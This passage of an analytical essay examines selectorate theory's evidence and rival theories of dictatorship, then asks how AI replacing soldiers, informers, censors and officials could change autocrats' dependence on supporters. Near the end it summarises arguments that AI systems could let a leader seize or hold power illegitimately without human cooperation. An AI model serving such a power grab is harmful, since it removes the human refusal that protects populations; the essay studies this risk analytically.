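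The measure of the selectorate (S) depends only on the legislature. A country scores 1 if voters elect its legislature, 0.5 if somebody else picks the members, and 0 if it has no legislature.

None of these items measures how many supporters a ruler needs. A civilian dictatorship that lets outsiders rise to the top, but has no contested elections or competing parties, scores 0.5 whether the dictator needs 100 supporters or 10,000. In the worked example, the ruler keeps 73% of the budget with 100 supporters but only 21% with 10,000.

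The scores can also contradict the definitions. An absolute monarchy without a legislature has an S of zero, which implies that nobody has a say in who is king, yet Saudi princes deposed King Saud. The same monarchy gets a point towards W for not being a military regime, so its winning coalition is scored as larger than the selectorate it is supposed to belong to. Bormann and colleagues found that W exceeds S in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 observations, each covering one country in one year. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues adjusted the ratio W/S to avoid dividing by zero, but it still exceeds 1, its logical maximum, in about 2,000 cases.

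They called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory, and the results looked impressive. Countries with larger coalitions had higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties, better public health and less corruption. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with 13.5 more years of life expectancy and a 20% to 40% fall in illiteracy. The book's most ambitious claim was that coalition size (W) predicted these outcomes more consistently than the other features of democracy.

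### What happened when Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy

To separate the effect of W from that of democracy, a researcher has to compare countries with similar democracy scores but different coalition sizes. Regression does this statistically by estimating how an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay the same. The two effects are hard to separate because W and the democracy score have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they always move together, so relatively few countries score high on one and low on the other.

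Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues handled the overlap with residualization. They used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then replaced the score in the main regression with the residual, the part that W and S did not predict. In many of their tests, they treated national income the same way.

Clarke and Stone showed that this does not control for democracy at all. Suppose that each extra point of democracy improves a country's schools by one point and that coalition size has no effect. Suppose also that countries with one more point of W average one more point of democracy. The residual contains only the democracy that W does not predict, so W's coefficient includes the effect of the rest. Each point of W then appears to improve schools by one point, when its true effect is zero.

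The algebra is short. Let D be the democracy score and r the residual, and suppose that

outcome = a + bW + cD

D = f + hW + r

Substituting the second line into the first gives

outcome = (a + cf) + (b + ch)W + cr

The true effect of W is b, but a regression on W and the democracy residuals r estimates b + ch. Because r is by construction uncorrelated with W, a regression that leaves out democracy altogether gives the same estimate. Clarke and Stone confirmed this with the book's data, where the coefficient of W on government spending was 7.76 both with and without the residuals.

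Clarke and Stone's best-known example is a fuller test of government spending as a percentage of national income. The theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions spend more. When the test used residuals for democracy and income, the coefficient of W, the measure of coalition size, was 2.32. This means that a country with the largest coalition would spend about 2.3 percentage points more of its national income than one with the smallest. When Clarke and Stone replaced the residuals with the actual democracy and income figures, the coefficient became −4.47, which contradicts the theory. Both results were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

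The savings rate shows that income was a problem as well as democracy. The book's coefficient for W was 12.64, and the correct one is −2.58. Income caused the reversal, since controlling for democracy alone would have made the coefficient larger. Richer countries save more and also tend to have larger coalitions, and residualization attributed income's effect on saving to W.

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from the book's two main empirical chapters. Of these, 37 held up, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, and correcting it would cut the 13.5 years to about three. The estimate for illiteracy was about three times too large. A few results, including those for trade, investment and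 immunity to measles, had looked weaker than they should have.

Thirty-seven out of 70 is far more than chance would produce if the tests were independent, but they are not. Many of the outcomes are closely related, and the 70 coefficients include separate ones for the book's two variables, W and W/S, which have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is probably so high because most countries elect a legislature of some kind, and in those countries S is 1, so W/S equals W.

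That near-identity matters because the loyalty norm depends on W/S. If W/S and W rise and fall together in the data, a result that seems to confirm the norm could arise entirely because private goods are cheaper to provide to a small coalition. The tests in the 2003 book therefore give almost no separate evidence that a larger pool of possible replacements makes supporters more loyal.

Clarke and Stone also tried another measure of W/S, drawn from G. Bingham Powell's work on elections. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and only two, for income and openness to trade, supported it. Powell studied established democracies, so we can probably learn little from this retest about juntas and monarchies.

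### What should a fair test hold constant?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told Clarke and Stone that they used residuals because democracy is itself a result of coalition size. If leaders allow free elections and a free press because they need many supporters, then holding democracy constant removes part of the effect of coalition size. The same applies to income, since large coalitions make countries richer according to the theory.

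This is a reasonable argument for leaving democracy and income out of some tests. A regression without them would estimate the whole effect of W, including any effect that works through free elections or wealth, provided that W causes those things and not the reverse. But it could not show that W matters more than democracy. Clarke and Stone point out that residuals don't help in either case, because a researcher who needs to control for democracy has to use the actual score and can otherwise leave it out.

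Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization but not the conclusion that coalition size fails to predict what governments provide. They ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

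The two sides asked different questions because they controlled for democracy differently. Polity's democracy score and the book's W share some components, such as how competitively the chief executive is chosen. Clarke and Stone held the whole democracy score constant, which also removes much of the variation in W. Morrow and colleagues held constant only the part of democracy that remains after removing W's components, which attributes all of those components' effects to W.

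The reply is good evidence that open recruitment of leaders and competition between parties are more closely associated with better government than other features of democracy are. This fits selectorate theory, but it also fits any theory in which competition for office disciplines leaders, whether or not those leaders count their supporters. The data can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because both sides used answers to questions about elections and parties as a stand-in for the size of the coalition.

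### Rulers' survival and unwritten rules

Selectorate theory also predicts that leaders with a small coalition and a large selectorate are the hardest to remove. Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) tests W and W/S against how long leaders survive, and Bormann and colleagues cite it as a more general critique of the indicators. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* likewise argues that flaws in measuring W and S cast doubt on the book's central findings about survival.

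Besides criticizing how coalition size is measured, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether there is any fixed number of supporters that a ruler needs in many dictatorships. In a democracy, the electoral rules determine roughly how many votes a leader needs. In many dictatorships, no rule governs who replaces the ruler, or nobody follows the rule that exists.

It can be hard to tell who belongs to a ruler's coalition before the ruler falls. No electoral rule gave CAPSAT, an army unit in Madagascar, a say in who was president. Its help in bringing Rajoelina to power in 2009 was a good reason to think that he needed its support, but that reason came from watching the unit topple his predecessor. If we count a group in a ruler's coalition only after it has brought that ruler down, the claim that rulers fall when they lose their coalition becomes true by definition.

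Specialists often disagree about who a government depended on, even when it fell or changed long ago. In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 country experts on which social groups kept each regime in power. Three out of four experts thought the military was part of the coalition behind Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire in 1980. Experts were evenly split on Saudi Arabia in 1997. Knutsen and colleagues suggest that some of this disagreement may reflect groups that had middling influence. That would be a problem for selectorate theory, which puts each person either inside or outside the coalition.

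The theory can still be useful for studying dictatorships. Before a crisis, an analyst who knows a country well can list the commanders and officials whose defection would be dangerous. But the list will depend on judgement, so two analysts who both accept the theory may make different predictions.

### Newer measures

The theory's own authors have since replaced the five-step scale. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022), they built a measure from the surveys of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts to rate countries' institutions year by year. Another paper of theirs, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022), gives the details. The measure has four parts:

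- how independently the body that runs elections can act;
- how independent opposition parties are of the ruling regime;
- how hard it is to form a party or take part in politics through one;
- how far the choice of leader rests on heredity, the military or a single ruling party.

For each part, they measure how far a country is from the average in standard deviations, a common unit of spread. The first two parts count towards a larger coalition, while barriers to parties and closed succession count towards a smaller one. They average the four and rescale the result so that the lowest score in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. W can now take thousands of values, which is an improvement because researchers can compare dictatorships that the old scale lumped together. But W is still not a headcount, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a country has twice as many essential supporters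 as one that scores 0.4.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the new measure with eight widely used indicators of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. It generally fitted the data better than the other indicators, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. The result for non-democracies is the most valuable, because the measure cannot do well there merely by distinguishing democracies from dictatorships. But a better fit does not establish causation, and both researchers helped create the theory they were testing.

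In their study of leaders' time in office, Melnick and colleagues also use the 2022 measure, but they compare each country with itself in other years. This is stronger than comparing different countries because it removes the effect of lasting differences in history, geography or culture. They estimate that when a country moves from 0.4 to 0.8 on this measure, roughly from the bottom quarter of their data to the top third, freedom of assembly rises by 1.2 standard deviations and equal access to public services by about 0.4. The share of rewards that is private goods falls by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

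The largest of these effects, on freedom of assembly, is the least informative because the measure of W overlaps with the outcome. A government that lets opposition parties operate freely will nearly always let people assemble. V-Dem's experts also supply both ratings, and an expert with a low opinion of a government may rate it low on both. The effect on public services is smaller but more convincing, because it doesn't follow from the definition of W.

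Melnick and colleagues got similar results when they replaced W with Polity's democracy score, as did Bueno de Mesquita and Smith in their paper on institutional change. They rightly present this as a sign that their findings are robust. But it also means neither study gives much reason to prefer coalition size to democracy as the explanation, which was the point in dispute in 2008.

In their paper on institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested the prediction that leaders enlarge their coalitions when they fear a revolution and shrink them when they fear a coup. They first estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from the leader's health and time in office, the state of the economy and existing institutions. They then looked at how W changed over three years and found the predicted pattern. In the theory, a frightened leader shrinks the coalition by purging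 it, but the data record only changes in rules about elections, parties and succession. Iraq was a one-party dictatorship both before and after Saddam Hussein's purge of 1979, so the purge itself would hardly have changed the measure of W.

Bormann and colleagues tried to count people more directly, using data on which ethnic groups hold power. Their S is the share of the population outside groups that face political discrimination, and their W is the share in groups represented in the executive. Both can take any value from 0 to 1, and W never exceeds S. They tested these measures on foreign aid, where the theory predicts that governments with smaller coalitions receive more, and concluded that the measures were a valid alternative to the existing ones.

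Measuring a ruling coalition by counting the members of ethnic groups with a seat in government makes sense where politics follows ethnic lines, but elsewhere there is little to count. Even where the method works, it treats every member of those groups as a supporter, so a herder who shares the president's ethnicity counts as much as the head of the presidential guard.

### Independent data on who supports a regime

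The expert survey by Knutsen and colleagues comes closest to an independent check. It covers about 2,000 regimes in nearly 200 countries between 1789 and 2020. The survey counts a group as a supporter if it backs the regime and losing its backing would substantially raise the chance that the regime falls. Experts rate the combined size of these groups on a five-point scale, from about 1% of the population or less to more than 30%. A statistical model combines their answers into a single score, which in practice runs from −3.9 to 2.9.

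Democracies have larger support coalitions than autocracies on average, as selectorate theory predicts. The median score is 1.6 for democracies and −0.6 for autocracies. Among autocracies, dominant-party regimes have larger coalitions than monarchies or military regimes.

But the variation within each type is large. More than 10% of the observations for military regimes score higher than the median dominant-party regime. Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser is one of them, with a score of about 1.3, although the 2003 measure of W deducts a point from any military regime. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that inferring the size of an autocracy's coalition from its institutions introduces considerable error.

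However, their data cannot simply replace W. The Soviet Union in the 1960s scores 1.8, above the median democracy, because the experts counted urban and rural workers among the regime's supporters. In selectorate theory, the same country is a textbook small coalition, because a few men at the top of the Party removed Khrushchev. Both descriptions can be right, since discontented workers could have endangered Soviet rule as a whole but had no way to replace one Soviet leader with another.

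*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports that regimes with larger support coalitions last longer, even among autocracies alone. Regimes backed by a wider range of groups also last longer. An otherwise average regime with only one supporting group has about a 10% chance of collapsing in a given year, compared with less than 4% for one with ten or more.

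This is compatible with selectorate theory's claim that small coalitions keep rulers safe, because the theory is about leaders, and a regime can outlive many leaders, as any stable democracy does. Larger coalitions go with fewer regime collapses through popular uprisings, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that a narrow coalition protects a ruler. Kiflemariam and Knutsen also warn that narrow coalitions are more exposed to coups, but their estimates show no clear link between coalition size and the risk of a coup.

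Together, the studies make a fairly good case that governments which have to compete for broad support provide more for the public. The evidence that the number of essential supporters explains this, beyond the effects of democracy in general, is weaker and comes largely from the researchers who developed the theory. There is even less evidence on what happens when a small coalition shrinks further, which is the change AI might bring about in a dictatorship.

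### Could the data detect machines replacing supporters?

The ruler who replaces 9,900 of her 10,000 supporters with machines still needs a compliant election authority. Opposition parties face the same restrictions, and the ruling party still chooses the leader. All four parts of the 2022 measure stay the same, so W does not change, even though the number of supporters it is meant to represent has fallen by 99%. The 2003 measure would not change either, and neither would one based on ethnic groups, as long as the same groups kept seats in the government.

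Knutsen and colleagues surveyed experts directly about coalition size, but the lowest category in their survey is about 1% of the population or less. In a country of a million people, an expert could not record a fall from 10,000 supporters to 100, because both numbers are in that category. Yet in the worked example, spending on public goods almost disappears over this range.

A researcher who used any of these datasets to study automation could therefore find no shrinkage in coalitions, but this would be weak evidence that they hadn't shrunk. The researcher might even see public services decline while measured W held steady, and count that as evidence against selectorate theory, although the theory predicts this decline if the actual coalition has shrunk.

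A useful test would need to track the people who command the armed units or can switch off or redirect the machines, and how much the ruler pays them, before and after automation. Some data on individuals exist. Knutsen and colleagues checked their survey against Paths to Power, a dataset on the backgrounds of cabinet ministers around the world since 1966. But a defence minister can stay in office long after the army has stopped taking the minister's orders, so data on cabinet ministers may not show who controls the army.

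## Do other theories of dictatorship predict something different?

Selectorate theory describes a ruler's supporters by how many of them she needs. It leaves out what they can learn about her, whether they trust one another, and which of them command troops. Theories that start from these factors can predict something quite different for a ruler who replaces part of her inner circle with AI.

The political scientist Milan Svolik divides a dictator's problems into power-sharing, which is conflict with the allies who help her rule, and control, which is conflict with the population they rule. No court or other independent authority can make either side keep an agreement, so violence is always possible. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) cites Svolik's count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of these changes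 broke official rules or established conventions, and almost half involved the military.

### How a ruler outgrows her allies

Allies support a dictator in return for a share of the money, posts and influence. Once she feels secure, she would rather keep that share for herself. In Svolik's model (*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, 2009), the allies can deter her only by threatening a coup. A failed coup can get the plotters killed, so they don't want to start one over a small offence, or one they aren't sure she committed.

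It is usually unclear whether a ruler is trying to grab power from her allies. If she dismisses a general, she may be removing a traitor or the last man able to stand up to her, and her other allies often can't tell which. If they do nothing, she becomes a little stronger and a coup becomes a little less likely to succeed, so she can try something bigger. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, and established once they cannot.

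Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, give a simple way to calculate how much harder each step makes it to remove her. Let λ be the ruler's own share of all political power in the country, and κ the share that any government needs to stay in office. She makes up the difference, κ − λ, by recruiting allies. A rival coalition has to reach κ without her. Everyone outside the government holds 1 − κ, so the rival needs another 2κ − 1 from her allies. The share of her allies who must defect is therefore

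(2κ − 1)/(κ − λ)

The table shows what happens if a government needs 60% of all power.

| Ruler's own power | Allies' power | Share of allies who must defect | Offer a rival must make, relative to current pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 67% | 133% |
| 40% | 20% | 100% | 200% |

The last column comes from each ally's decision whether to rebel. An ally who stays loyal keeps his pay, b, if the rebellion fails and gets nothing if it succeeds. An ally who rebels gets the rival's offer either way, minus a punishment, r, if the rebellion fails. Allies learn of the offer in secret and judge it slightly differently, so nobody knows how many others will rebel. Boix and Svolik show that an ally who is indifferent between staying and rebelling should consider every share of rebels, from none to all, equally likely. If the rebellion needs a share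 f of the allies to succeed, he therefore puts its chance of failure at f. Staying is worth f × b to him and rebelling is worth the offer minus f × r, so he rebels if the offer exceeds f × (b + r). The table sets the punishment equal to the pay (r = b).

The more power the ruler already holds, the more she gains from each further increase. Moving from 10% to 20% of all power raises the share of allies who must defect by 10 percentage points, while moving from 30% to 40% raises it by 33. Above 40%, she still needs some allies to rule, but they can no longer replace her, because everyone else in the country combined holds less than the 60% needed to govern.

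### What a council is for

Allies can punish a ruler's broken promise only if they know about it. In Boix and Svolik's model, the government has money to share in good years and none in bad ones, and only the ruler knows which it is. An ally who receives nothing can't tell whether the ruler is cheating. To keep her honest, the allies have to threaten rebellion whenever they go unpaid, so the coalition can break up in a bad year even if the ruler has kept her word.

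A council that reviews revenue and spending removes this doubt. Suppose the ruler has promised her allies 40% of the money in good years, four years in ten are bad, and a rebellion by unpaid allies would succeed half the time. She keeps her promise only if she values next year at 80% or more of this one without a council, or 69% or more with one. If she becomes strong enough to cut the chance of a successful rebellion to one in four, the thresholds rise to 89% and 82%. A ruler who values next year at 75% of this one would then break her promise even with a council.

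Councils also let allies see how the ruler treats the others. In a version of Myerson's model that Gehlbach and colleagues set out, each ally sees only his own pay if there is no council, so the ruler can cheat one ally while the other keeps working for her.

The Politburo, the top committee of the Soviet Communist Party, fits this account well. Its members generally followed its rules until Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938. The formal rules barely changed after that, but Stalin was too strong for his colleagues to unseat. He made decisions with four to eight favourites at informal meetings. When ill health kept him away from Moscow between 1950 and 1952, the ruling group held about 40 formal meetings a year without him and set up committees with clear rules. Collective leadership returned after his death, and in 1957 several members tried to remove Khrushchev because they suspected he was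 preparing to eliminate them.

The Soviet case suggests that we can learn little from a committee's size and written rules unless its members can act against the leader, but it is a single case chosen to illustrate the theory. Boix and Svolik also found that export concentration and the end of the Cold War affected whether dictatorships had legislatures, in the directions they predicted, but both are only indirect measures of the balance of power inside a ruling circle.

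### When removing one ally endangers the rest

Gehlbach and colleagues also describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and others in which members of a ruling group can band together to eliminate colleagues with less combined power, but cannot promise to stop there. Suppose a dictator with power of 20 rules with four colleagues who have 3, 4, 5 and 10. This group is stable. The four colleagues have 22 between them, enough to remove the dictator, but the member with 10 refuses to help because the three weakest have 12 and would remove him next. Nor will anyone help the dictator purge a colleague, since she could then eliminate all her helpers.

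Now suppose a machine takes over the weakest member's job and his power disappears. The other three have a combined power of 19, so the dictator can eliminate all of them on her own. They have lost the protection his power gave them, even though the machine didn't take their jobs.

### Personal rule and divided insiders

In *Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) ask why some dictators concentrate so much more power in their own hands than others. Members of an inner circle all want the regime to survive, but they compete with one another for power and resources. The dictator has to bargain with them as a bloc if they are united, but if they are divided, he can reward one faction with what he takes from another. The chapter's measure of personal rule covers such things as whether the dictator controls appointments to the party's leadership,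 runs the security services himself and jails or kills officers, but not how many supporters he has.

Islam Karimov was the last Communist Party leader of Soviet Uzbekistan and the first dictator of the independent country. The rest of the political elite had also made their careers in the party, but they put up little resistance when Karimov sidelined it before independence. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, attributes this to ethnic conflicts within the ruling coalition, whose members distrusted one another too much to unite against him.

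Geddes and colleagues find that personal rule makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led regimes end sooner. If machines let a dictator rule without his junta or party, they might therefore prolong a military-led regime but shorten a party-led one. A regime is also especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator with great personal power dies. These findings don't contradict selectorate theory, because they are about regimes rather than leaders.

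Kaire's argument contradicts selectorate theory, which holds that a ruler who needs more supporters has less freedom to do as she likes. Kaire thinks that a dictator who shares power with many different groups has more freedom, because the groups struggle to agree on when to act against the dictator or who should rule afterwards, and each fears that another will take the dictator's side. In Kaire's view, only a small group of actors with common interests can hold a dictator back. Miguel de la Madrid, president of Mexico in the 1980s, recalled that his power kept growing once the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard realised that he had other options.

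To test this, Kaire scored 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 on two scales, power-sharing and cohesion. Power-sharing is higher where the military has a role in politics, where the ruling party can outlive the dictator, or where the legislature allows some real competition. Cohesion is lower where the dictator has split the military command, where the army and party both hold power, or where strong interest groups and independent courts divide insiders. The combined score gives cohesion more weight when insiders have more power, so a united elite with hardly any power, as in North Korea, scores low. The two scales correlate at only 0.23, which supports treating them separately.

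The combined score predicted repression better than two established measures based only on power-sharing. Countries where insiders could act together had better human rights records and attracted more foreign investment, although an earlier study with a narrower measure of insiders' strength found no link with investment.

However, Kaire did not test the score against the size of the winning coalition (W). Cohesion depends on the number of distinct interests among insiders, so 10,000 officers from one corps could be more cohesive than five rival ministers. The results are good evidence that divisions weaken insiders, but much weaker evidence that a small group constrains a ruler better than a large one. Divisions may also help the regime as a whole. Kiflemariam and Knutsen suggest that groups with different resources protect it against different threats.

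### Why repression gives armies leverage

A ruler can use the police against a few dissidents, but only the army can defeat a large, organised and possibly violent opposition. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) models an army that uses the ruler's dependence on it to demand more autonomy and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the government breaks the resulting deal.

The army is most likely to intervene when the threat from the population is moderate, and Svolik's data on military interventions support this. If the threat is small, the ruler doesn't need the army much and has no reason to make it powerful. If the threat is very large, she gives the army what it wants, so it has little reason to intervene. If the threat is moderate, she may refuse the demands of an army that is already strong enough to intervene.

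The same problem arises with the secret police. Dragu and Przeworski show in *Preventive Repression* that agents who stop opponents from organising can use their position to gain political influence and reduce what the ruler keeps for herself. Repression may protect her from the population while making her more dependent on the agents who carry it out.

### If AI removed half of the inner circle

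Suppose a ruler needs the support of 100 people and software takes over the work of 50 of them.

In selectorate theory, the outcome depends on the 50 supporters who remain. The worked example implies that if they feel secure, the ruler's share of the budget barely changes, rising from 73% to 74%. On a budget of $1 billion, spending on public goods halves from $6.5 million to $3.2 million, and each remaining supporter's pay rises from $2.6 million to $5.1 million. The ruler was already keeping close to the most she could, so the savings go almost entirely to the remaining supporters.

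Boix and Svolik's model can produce a much larger change, depending on who gains the power of the 50 allies who leave. Suppose again that a government needs 60% of all power, and that the ruler has 20% while her 100 allies share 40% equally. If the machines obey only her, she gains half of the allies' power, which raises her share to 40%. Removing her would then require every remaining ally to defect, whereas half of the original 100 were enough before.

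But if the remaining 50 allies control the machines, they still hold 40% of all power. Allies with half of that power must still defect, which now means 25 people instead of 50. Boix and Svolik's model depends only on how much power defects, so by itself it implies no change. If the 25 trust one another, though, they can probably agree on a plan more easily than 50 could, which would make the ruler less secure than before.

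The change also affects how easily the ruler's allies can tell when she is cheating. They will find it harder if the officials who left had prepared the accounts for a ruling council and the software now reports only to her. They may find it easier if every council member can inspect the software's records.

When AI replaces some of a dictator's supporters, his control depends on who can then put down an uprising. The generals keep their leverage if software replaces 50 civilian advisers, but if it replaces the generals themselves, their leverage disappears or passes to whoever runs the machines, even if that is a unit of a dozen technicians.

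These effects will often occur together, because a ruler who shrinks her inner circle may also sideline its council and take personal command of the troops. Telling the theories apart would require cases in which only one of these changed.

If a ruler replaced civilian insiders with AI but left the council and the army alone, a later decline in public services and a rise in the remaining insiders' pay would support selectorate theory. If AI had made her stronger, power-sharing theory would instead suggest that she could now cheat those insiders. Control theory gives no reason to expect the decline in services or the rise in pay.

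The best evidence for power-sharing theory would come from two rulers who cut their inner circles to the same size and left similar officers in command. Suppose one ruler's allies could still inspect the accounts together and she kept her promises to them, while the other ruler dealt with each ally separately and later purged them. Neither the number of supporters nor control of the troops could explain that difference.

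Control theory would gain support if the machines' operators won larger budgets and more say over policy as protests grew, then lost them as protests faded, while the rest of the inner circle and the council's powers stayed the same. A defender of selectorate theory could reply that the operators had joined the winning coalition, but the basic model doesn't explain why their rewards would rise and fall with the protests.

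## Which of a ruler's supporters could AI replace?

Rulers want subordinates who are both capable and loyal, but capable people are more dangerous. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain this with a model of a ruler choosing an adviser. A competent adviser is better at telling strong plots from weak ones, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better at judging when he would gain by betraying her.

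Suppose a rival offers a minister $10 million if he joins a plot and it succeeds. If it fails, the punishment is as bad for him as losing $20 million. One plot in three is strong enough to succeed. A minister who can't tell which plots are strong would lose $10 million on average by joining, so he stays loyal, while one who can tell joins only the strong ones. The ruler is therefore safer with the less competent minister, though he serves her worse. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators sacrifice competence for this reason, especially when they are weak.

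Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that AI might free rulers from this trade-off by monitoring subordinates or by replacing them. China's Zero Trust system did the first when it searched government databases for corrupt officials.

Monitoring can deter plots even if the software misses most of them. The capable minister gains $10 million if a strong plot stays secret and loses $20 million if the ruler discovers it in time. Once the software exposes more than a third of strong plots, he is better off staying loyal, and the ruler can risk hiring capable people.

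In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power illegitimately has so far needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. If AI systems could do all the work, a leader who controlled them would no longer need to persuade anyone. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks the need for human help limits repression, because people are often unwilling to be as cruel as their orders require.

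These arguments are about whether people can refuse to help a ruler. Under selectorate theory, it also matters whether those who refuse could put a rival in power, which a general might be able to do but a censor could not.

### Soldiers and police

Commanders with troops are usually the supporters a ruler most needs to keep, as Rajoelina found when the army unit CAPSAT turned against him in Madagascar. But commanders have this power only while their soldiers obey them.

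So far, AI has taken over more of the surveillance than of the coercion. *Tyranny of City Brain* describes China's Skynet, a network of 20 million cameras that detects and recognises vehicles and pedestrians. In 2017, two Chinese writers compared 50,000 surveillance cameras to 50,000 police officers who never sleep. But cameras can't arrest people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that although autocrats can now see far more than before, they still rely on coercion, carried out by people who can shirk, defect or disobey.

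AI surveillance did not stop protests in Iran, and the regime still needed people who were willing to kill. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that women kept defying the code and that millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

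Rulers have long hired foreigners for this work. Gunitsky mentions the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine emperors and a foreign battalion for putting down internal revolts, which Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars to build in 2011. Foreign soldiers would find it hard to rule the country themselves. They also have fewer friends and relatives in the crowd than local soldiers do, and an obedient machine would have none.

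Drones already do much of the killing in Ukraine, but people still launch, supply and repair them. Controlling a city is a different task from fighting a war, because the ruler usually wants crowds to go home and the city to keep working.

If machines could do that job and obeyed only the ruler, the generals would have no troops and the winning coalition (W) would shrink. If machines replaced only the privates and the generals stayed in command, W would stay the same, but the generals would become more dangerous because they would no longer have to persuade thousands of soldiers to join a coup.

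Ordinary police officers are mostly outside the coalition, so replacing them with AI would reduce only functional dependence, the ruler's need for their work. But a police force that never refuses an order would let a ruler repress people more harshly, even if her coalition stayed the same size.

### Informers and censors

Informers tell a ruler what people hide from the police. In China, neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations still do much of this work, according to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. Some also settle disputes. The Diplomat (2023) describes the Fengqiao experience, a Mao-era approach that Xi Jinping has revived, in which local people watch one another and resolve conflicts before they become serious. A camera may record a quarrel over unpaid wages, but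 people are still needed to resolve it and get the workers paid.

An informer can't put someone else in power by withholding information, but the head of the secret police might be able to, because he decides which reports reach the ruler. Replacing his informers with software would weaken him only if the reports went to someone else.

Censors have even less say in who rules, and AI has probably taken over more of their work than any other group's. Human reviewers did most of the censoring in the early days of China's internet, but they could no longer keep up as the number of users grew, reaching 1.05 billion by 2023. Platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin therefore adopted AI tools that scan text, photos and video and can block posts automatically, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

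These tools may fail when a ruler needs them most. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested AI on Chinese censorship data and found that it was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. People who fear punishment avoid saying anything sensitive, which leaves the software fewer examples to learn from. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and more data did not easily solve the problem. Newer models may do better because they can draw on general knowledge of politics and need fewer examples of banned posts.

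People also adapt to censorship. During protests against China's covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a filter to detect.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction errors will persist however good AI becomes. Suppose software that is right about 99% of people scans a million, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police pursue everyone it flags, they waste time and make enemies. If they raise the threshold, they miss more of the real threats.

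Better software would help more than this argument implies. If it were right about 99.99% of people, it would flag only about 100 innocent ones, few enough for the police to check. The stronger objection is that people learn what the software looks for and stop doing it. Local officials also distort the data, for instance by underreporting trouble when their superiors want calm. As a result, software that identified dissidents almost perfectly one year might miss them the next.

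False alarms are a much smaller problem when a ruler watches her own supporters. If five of 100 insiders were plotting, software that judged 99% of the insiders correctly would find the five and wrongly accuse about one other person. It would probably be less accurate in practice, since it would have few past plots to learn from and some insiders would know how it worked. But software that is nearly useless for finding dissidents among a million people could still be good enough to deter a cabinet minister. In the earlier example, the minister stays loyal once the software exposes more than a third of strong plots.

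### Officials

Like the tax clerk in the first section, most officials do work that the ruler needs, but they cannot choose the ruler. Gunitsky gives two examples of governments that want AI to do such work.

The more ambitious plan comes from the United Arab Emirates. Gunitsky writes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are to take over half of federal government operations within two years. The government's announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, sets a target of 50% of government "sectors, services, and operations" and mentions autonomous decision-making. But a department can use AI agents without cutting staff. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised to train every federal employee and announced no job cuts.

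Under the plan, the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their progress. The plan does not threaten the rulers of the seven emirates, who choose the president and could replace him. The president's brother, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, oversees the project.

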